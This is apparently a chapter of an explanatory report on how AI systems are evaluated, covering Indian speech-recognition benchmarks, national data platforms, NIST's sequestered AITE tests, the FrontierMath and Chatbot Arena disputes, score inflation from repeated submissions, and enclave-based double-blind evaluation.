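| System | Hindi | Urdu | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 7.0% | 20.9% | 24.8% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 9.1% | 18.4% | 25.6% |
| AI4Bharat's IndicConformer | 8.2% | 8.1% | 35.4% | 24.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9% | 35.4% | 49.0% | 60.4% |

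An average over all speakers would hide large differences between places. District error rates ranged from about 4% to 44%. Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, far from where most people speak the language, had error rates of 55% to 65%. The figures for single districts are rough because the Hindi data average only nine minutes of speech per district.

One of the platform's hosts also developed IndicConformer, a system that the platform tests. The team used IndicConformer to draft the reference transcripts in Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili. It ranked first or second in all four languages, but fourth to eighth in the other 11. If reviewers left some of its plausible mistakes in the transcripts, the benchmark would favor it. However, native speakers checked every draft, and six rounds of cross-checking followed. The high ranks could also be because the team chose IndicConformer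 for languages it was already good at, or because some strong competitors did not support all four. To check whether the drafts affected the rankings, the team could have people transcribe a random sample without seeing a draft, then rescore every system on it.

The August results show why a platform needs clear version numbers. Josh Talks says they cover the same 536 hours, yet all nine systems that also appear in the April paper have lower Hindi error rates in August. IndicConformer's fell from 8.2% to 6.5%, while its Punjabi error rate rose from 14.9% to 19.1%. The number of Urdu passages also fell, from about 14,700 to 13,739. A change in the passages or the accepted spellings could explain much of this, so the difference between April and August does not measure progress.

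Josh Talks reports that three systems, including ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, had error rates below 20% in all 14 languages in its August comparison. But the comparison leaves out Maithili, in which no system had an error rate below 24.7% in April.

The analysis of individual faults is more useful to a developer. Scribe v2 wrote about 7% of Urdu passages in Devanagari, and these passages accounted for 52% of its Urdu errors. The system had mostly recognized the words in them, so converting the passages to the right script would lower its Urdu error rate from 17.9% to about 10.3%.

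If the department added a telephone service to the helpline, it could use these results to choose which speech systems to try. It would still need its own test, because the error rate counts every word equally. A system that transcribes the widow's income as 90,000 rupees instead of 9,000 could get every other word right and still cause the assistant to turn her away.

### Shared software, computing and data elsewhere

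Other countries' platforms provide different parts of an evaluation:

| Platform | What it offers an evaluator | What the evaluator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect (UK) | Software for running tests, and public benchmarks | Suitable items and access to a model |
| Moonshot (Singapore) | Benchmarks and tools for red-teaming | Items for the local task |
| NAIRR pilot (US) | Computing, datasets and models for researchers | A test and the software to run it |
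| AI Hub (South Korea) | Large datasets, many of them in Korean | Proof that models have not trained on them |

Inspect comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. An evaluator supplies a dataset, a procedure for getting responses from the model and a scorer, and Inspect runs the test and logs it. The department could load its 600 questions and use the same setup for every version of the assistant. Moonshot comes from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both programs are free and open source, so an organization can run them on its own computers. If it tests another company's model, however, that company still receives the questions.

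The US National Science Foundation leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which mainly addresses a shortage of computing power. Researchers apply for access with a project proposal. Access could help evaluators use methods that require them to run a model themselves, such as measuring its loss on new text.

South Korea's AI Hub is closer to AIKosh. It publishes government-funded datasets for developing AI, many of them split into training and validation files. The split helps developers, but the validation files do not provide an independent test because they are meant for use during development.

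### The international network's guidance

Evaluators who use the same software can still get results that are not comparable, because their prompts, settings and servers can differ. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science addressed this problem in its best-practice document of July 2026. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members, not including India.

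The document is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It advises them to survey public benchmarks, read some of the items, and record what each benchmark measures and how that relates to their purpose. They should try a few items before the full run and compare the results with published scores. A large difference may mean that the company hosting the model has set it up badly, since the same model can perform differently on different providers' servers. Evaluators should also keep complete logs, including those of any model that grades the responses.

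The network suggests version numbers with three parts. On the helpline test, correcting an answer key might change version 1.0.0 to 1.0.1, adding questions about housing would make it 1.1.0, and a redesign would make it 2.0.0.

The guidance explicitly excludes how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results. It also leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents and measurements of how often a model behaves in a certain way. So it could help the department run its questions properly, but not write them or decide whether 84% is good enough for a launch. The network also does not say what evaluators with little money should do first, which is a serious gap for the small organizations that might benefit most from shared resources.

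### Arguments for and against national platforms

The main argument for public funding is that many users benefit from data that no single user would pay for. BMZ Digital's *Building an Open and Responsible Voice Technology Ecosystem* (2026) recommends treating India's basic speech datasets as public goods for this reason, among others. A company may earn too little from Maithili speakers to justify collecting thousands of their conversations, but once the data exist, every developer and public service can use them. Products are also easier to compare on a shared test than when each company reports results on its own data.

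Open test data can end up in training data. AIKosh's terms forbid automated copying of its content without permission, but any registered user can download an open dataset, and many of the available licenses allow training. Bhogale and colleagues found that systems with low error rates on FLEURS, a public speech benchmark, often did much worse on Voice of India. They see public test sets as vulnerable to over-optimization. Their comparison is weak evidence of this because Voice of India's spontaneous conversations are also harder to transcribe than FLEURS's recordings of people reading aloud.

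Keeping test data secret also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the answer key. A platform can publish some items and keep the rest private, as Voice of India does. Comparing error rates on the two parts can then reveal whether published items leaked into training data. For example, if a system's error rate falls from 12% to 6% on the published part but only from 12% to 11% on the private part, most of the improvement is limited to items that the developer could have trained on. This check works only if the two parts were equally hard and the private part stays private. Some bodies go further and never release their test data, as in NIST's hidden-data program.

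Critics also object that the number of datasets does not show their quality. Rediff's *Karnataka Launches Tathyakosh.in To Centralise India's Public Data* (2026) reports that the new state index lists more than 1.5 million datasets, over 100 times as many as AIKosh. The larger count does not make the index 100 times as useful, because ten years of monthly rainfall figures for 30 districts could count as one dataset or as 3,600.

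Sachdeva makes a similar criticism of AIKosh. The ministry set no targets for it, and the growth figures do not show whether the data helped anyone build anything. Sachdeva suggests having a team of specialists check the data and publishing a list of projects that use it. A large catalog can still help people find data in neglected fields, but for evaluators, a better measure than catalog size would be the number of test sets with a clear origin, a stated purpose and independently checked answers.

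The third objection is that a state host may influence what the tests measure. A ministry has little reason to publish a test that shows its own services giving people wrong answers. It may also want domestic companies to do well. The IndiaAI Mission, which pays for AIKosh, has selected 12 startups, including Sarvam AI, to develop Indian models. If it also ran a national leaderboard, it would be ranking models it had supported.

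Digital Watch's *Digital Democracy Leveraging the Bhashini Stack* reports that participants in a discussion of Indian voice technology agreed that the country needed a nationally coordinated evaluation framework, perhaps with a single leaderboard. One speaker, Amitabh Nag of the government's Bhashini translation program, argued that acceptance depends more on what audiences find understandable than on rankings. A single leaderboard would give every developer a reason to optimize for the same test, including any faults in it.

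Private hosts have their own interests. OpenAI chose the questions for IndQA by testing its own models, and AI4Bharat tests its own speech system on Voice of India. A government can at least pay for tests that no company would find profitable. The best safeguard is to separate the roles. The state would pay for the platform, an independent group would choose the topics and publish its reasons before any model is tested, and others could still run competing tests. AIKosh already accepts data from universities, companies and nonprofits, but its own team decides what to publish. A group that helps widows claim pensions could contribute questions that officials often get wrong, as long as the ministry could not reject them to avoid embarrassing results.

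## Testing on data that developers never see

Sequestered data are test data that an outside body holds and never releases to model developers. Developers can't train on the items or tune a model to them, so a high score is better evidence of ability than the same score on a public benchmark. However, everyone else has to trust the body that holds the items.

### How a sequestered test works

Suppose that a public testing institute hosts the helpline test. The steps could look like this:

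1. The data owner supplies the items. The department hands over its 600 questions and keys, and states what the score should show.
2. The host checks and stores them. Its staff answer a sample without seeing the keys, remove duplicates, publish the scoring rule and keep the files on a closed system.
3. The host queries each model with the same prompts and settings.
4. A grader on the host's system scores the responses.
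5. The host publishes each score with its margin of error, but not the items or the responses.

The host can also publish separate scores for Hindi and English without revealing a question.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

On July 27, NIST (2026) announced a program of such tests, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), with separate tracks for data and models. Data providers submit a task and an original dataset that others cannot obtain, and learn how leading models perform. Model providers submit models and see how they compare with others on the same data. Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules.

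AITE began with three image-analysis tests and the results of one unnamed open-source model from fall 2025. The scores below come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, with 95% confidence intervals. Lower scores are better in all three tests. The last column shows the score that a program ignoring the images would get under the scoring rules.

| Test | Task | Items | Model's score | Ignoring the images |
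|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Give the probabilities that an image shows no quantum dot, one or two | 641 | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Genomics | Judge whether every listed genetic variant is correct | 10,000 | 0.5606 (0.5492–0.5721) | 0.5 |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.0688 (0.0309–0.104) | 1 |

Quantum dots are tiny structures that trap single electrons, and the images show how they respond to changing voltages. An algorithm assigned the labels and four experts checked them, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Quantum Dot Control* (2026). The score is the mean squared error of the three probabilities. A program that always answers one third for each state gets

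((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) / 3 = 0.22

when the label is certain, and less when it is not. The model did worse than that. But a model that always put 100% on one state and was right 60% of the time would also score 0.27, so the result may reflect overconfidence more than an inability to read the images.

In the genomics test, the score is the average of two error rates: how often the model accepts a list that contains a mistake, and how often it rejects a correct one. A program that always gives the same answer would score 0.5, and the model did clearly worse. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) explains that the images come from difficult regions of the genome. Difficulty could explain a score near 0.5, but not one reliably above it. The model may consistently misread some feature of the images, or the prompt or answer keys may be faulty,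 but outsiders can't tell which without seeing the test items.

The public safety score looks much better, but it depends on how the test weighs two kinds of mistake. Under the weights in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026),

score = miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

A single false alarm among 3,000 items would add at least 0.66, so a score of 0.0688 means the model raised none and missed 6.9% of the emergencies. These weights penalize a false alarm 20 times as much as a miss, which is surprising for emergencies. If the specification swapped the two penalties by mistake, the multiplier is 4.95, and a model with 2% misses and 1% false alarms would get about the same score. The videos are also scripted, so real emergencies may look different.

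In mid-August 2026, the results page still listed only this model, and there appear to be no published results since. The program is at the start of the four phases in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026):

| Phase | New tests and models | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (current) | Very few | Practise working with outside partners |
| 2 | A small number | Add new kinds of task and methods of evaluation |
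| 3 | A large number | Increase the scale |
| 4 | A large and growing number | Adapt to new needs |

The road map gives no dates because progress depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organizations take part. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and full automation. For now, it warns in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* that results on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones. On the same page, NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive government material. But the road map lists sufficient security for operational data of this kind as a long-term aim, so an owner of confidential records should ask which protections are already in place.

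### Queries that reveal the items

Even if a benchmark's host keeps its files secret, a developer that runs the model on its own servers still receives every question. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that even with contracts and a no-logging policy, questions could accidentally enter later training data.

The host can avoid this by running the model on its own computers. That is simple for models with public weights (parameters), but companies rarely share the weights of their best proprietary models, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

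### The dispute over FrontierMath

The host may also have commitments that the public doesn't know about. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Epoch AI did not acknowledge OpenAI's support in its FrontierMath paper until then.

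In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, objected that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems by email, to prevent leaks. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu replied that the lack of openness was a mistake. The contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to much of the dataset. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

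Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with others.

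Critics on LessWrong replied that nobody could verify a verbal promise, and that a promise not to train on the problems was too narrow because OpenAI could still test many versions of a model on them and keep the changes that raised the score. FrontierMath would then be validation data for OpenAI but an unseen test for its competitors.

None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was accurate. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. That set was still being developed, although Besiroglu's reply had described it as if it already existed.

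A set of 50 problems can only expose a large advantage. For a model that scores about 25%, the difference between its scores on the 250 problems with shared solutions and the other 50 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. OpenAI also has the questions for those 50, so it could work out the answers itself.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. The benchmark's page now states that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. This disclosure lets readers discount OpenAI's results, but it does not remove the advantage OpenAI gets from that access.

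### Wrong keys that outsiders can't find

FrontierMath also shows how long errors can survive in a hidden test. Epoch AI had estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12 more, together 42% of the original 350.

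SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had a comparable share of faults, so secrecy did not cause the errors. Outsiders could audit those tasks, but only 12 FrontierMath problems are public. Even if outsiders checked all 12 and found no errors, up to 22% of the rest could be faulty, and more if Epoch AI had chosen the public ones with special care.

Some tests do not need a secret answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents 68 open problems for which a model must write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The problems can be public because there is no stored answer to leak. The formal statements can still contain mistakes, and Epoch AI had an AI system write 18 of them. Once someone publishes a proof, that problem becomes much less useful as a test. The approach doesn't work for the widow's question, because her answer comes from the department's rules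 and someone has to write it into a key.

### How repeated submissions inflate a score

A developer can get a misleading score without seeing a single item. Suppose it submits ten variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and publishes only the best result. Each score differs from 80% by chance, and the developer picks the luckiest. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve,

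expected best score = true accuracy + c × standard error

where c is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. With a standard error of 1.8 points, as for 500 items, the results are:

| Variants | c | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 |

The best of ten equally good variants would therefore score about 82.8%, but its expected score on a new set of items would still be 80%.

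In practice, the inflation is usually smaller, because variants of one model tend to fail on the same items. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 1.4 points. The variant with the best score may also really be better than the others, and only a test on fresh items can show how much of its lead is due to luck.

Developers can also use repeated scores to learn about the hidden answer keys. The contractor could submit one version of the assistant that answers "yes" to every pension question and another that answers "no". The difference between their scores would show which answer is more common, and the contractor could then make the assistant favor that answer without improving its grasp of the rules.

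### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who enter a prompt and choose the better of two responses from anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few companies could test many private variants of their models there and withhold the weaker results. Meta had tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Trask and colleagues cite this case as a sign that benchmark manipulation is an urgent problem.

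Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to show the role of chance, and the copies received ratings 17 points apart. They also found that access to data was unequal. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 models with public weights together received about 30%. In their experiments, training on arena data raised a model's win rate on similar prompts by up to 112% in relative terms.

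The arena's operators, LMArena, disputed much of this. They said their policy on private testing was public, any developer could submit more models, and the paper had undercounted open models. They noted that the 112% figure came from an automatic benchmark, not from human votes. They also said they published a score only for the model a company released, rather than picking the highest score from its private tests.

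That last point is a good answer only if the published rating rests on votes cast after the company chose its variant. The choice does not inflate a rating based on new votes, but keeping the earlier votes would preserve some of the inflation. The policy had also failed in a prominent case in April 2025, when the arena listed a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned to please voters and that differed from the model people could download. Fresh votes would not remove the advantage in data either, since a company with data from more votes can learn more about what voters like.

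### Limits, rotation and delayed release

No single remedy solves all of these problems:

| Remedy | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Submission limits | Choice of the luckiest variant | Submissions under several names |
| Rotating items | Use of items leaked in earlier rounds | Fewer items in each round |
| Delayed release of old items | Undetected errors in keys | Decisions already based on wrong scores |
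| Secure computing | Exposure of items and weights | Wrong keys and repeated submissions |

A limit of two variants reduces the expected inflation in the example from 2.8 points to 1.0. Publishing every result also helps, because readers can see how many attempts a company made. NIST's *AITE Overview* says that AITE posts results for all submitted systems and names the organizations behind them.

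Rotating question sets makes each score less precise. If the department divides its 600 questions into three sets and uses one per release, the margin of error at a score of 80% grows from 3.2 to 5.5 percentage points. The department also has to put scores from the three sets on a common scale before it can compare releases.

Once a test set is retired, the host can publish it with the answer keys and the models' responses. Outsiders can then find errors, and the host can correct the old scores. This works best if developers submit their final models before the host uses the set, so that nobody can adjust a model in response. Developers can train later models on the published questions, so the next set should not contain close variants of them.

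### Secure computing

Secure computing tries to hide the items from the developer and the weights from the host at the same time. It relies on an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One side starts an enclave, usually on a cloud service.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave, using a secret built into it at the factory. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to.
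3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted. Each side can hide parts of its code from the other if those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
4. After both sides approve the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same kind of signed fingerprint to safety benchmarks. Because the fingerprint identifies the enclave's software, users can refuse a version with a known vulnerability.

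OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset), so neither side risked exposing a secret. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (August 2026) announced a trial that used confidential material. The evaluation institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts about harmful content.

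Isaac and colleagues state that Google could not see the prompts, but the technical paper by Trask and colleagues supports a weaker claim. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, and the team could not inspect all of it or restrict it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. An enclave generally protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not conspire against them, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model was being tested.

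The paper gives no scores, so the trial is evidence that the procedure can run but not evidence of how safe the model is. The model ran on a single processor, but the largest models would need many linked enclaves. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

That bottleneck makes an enclave impractical for a welfare department with 600 questions. The department can instead ask the contractor to build on a model with public weights, then run the test on the department's own computers, or it can keep a fresh set of questions for each release.
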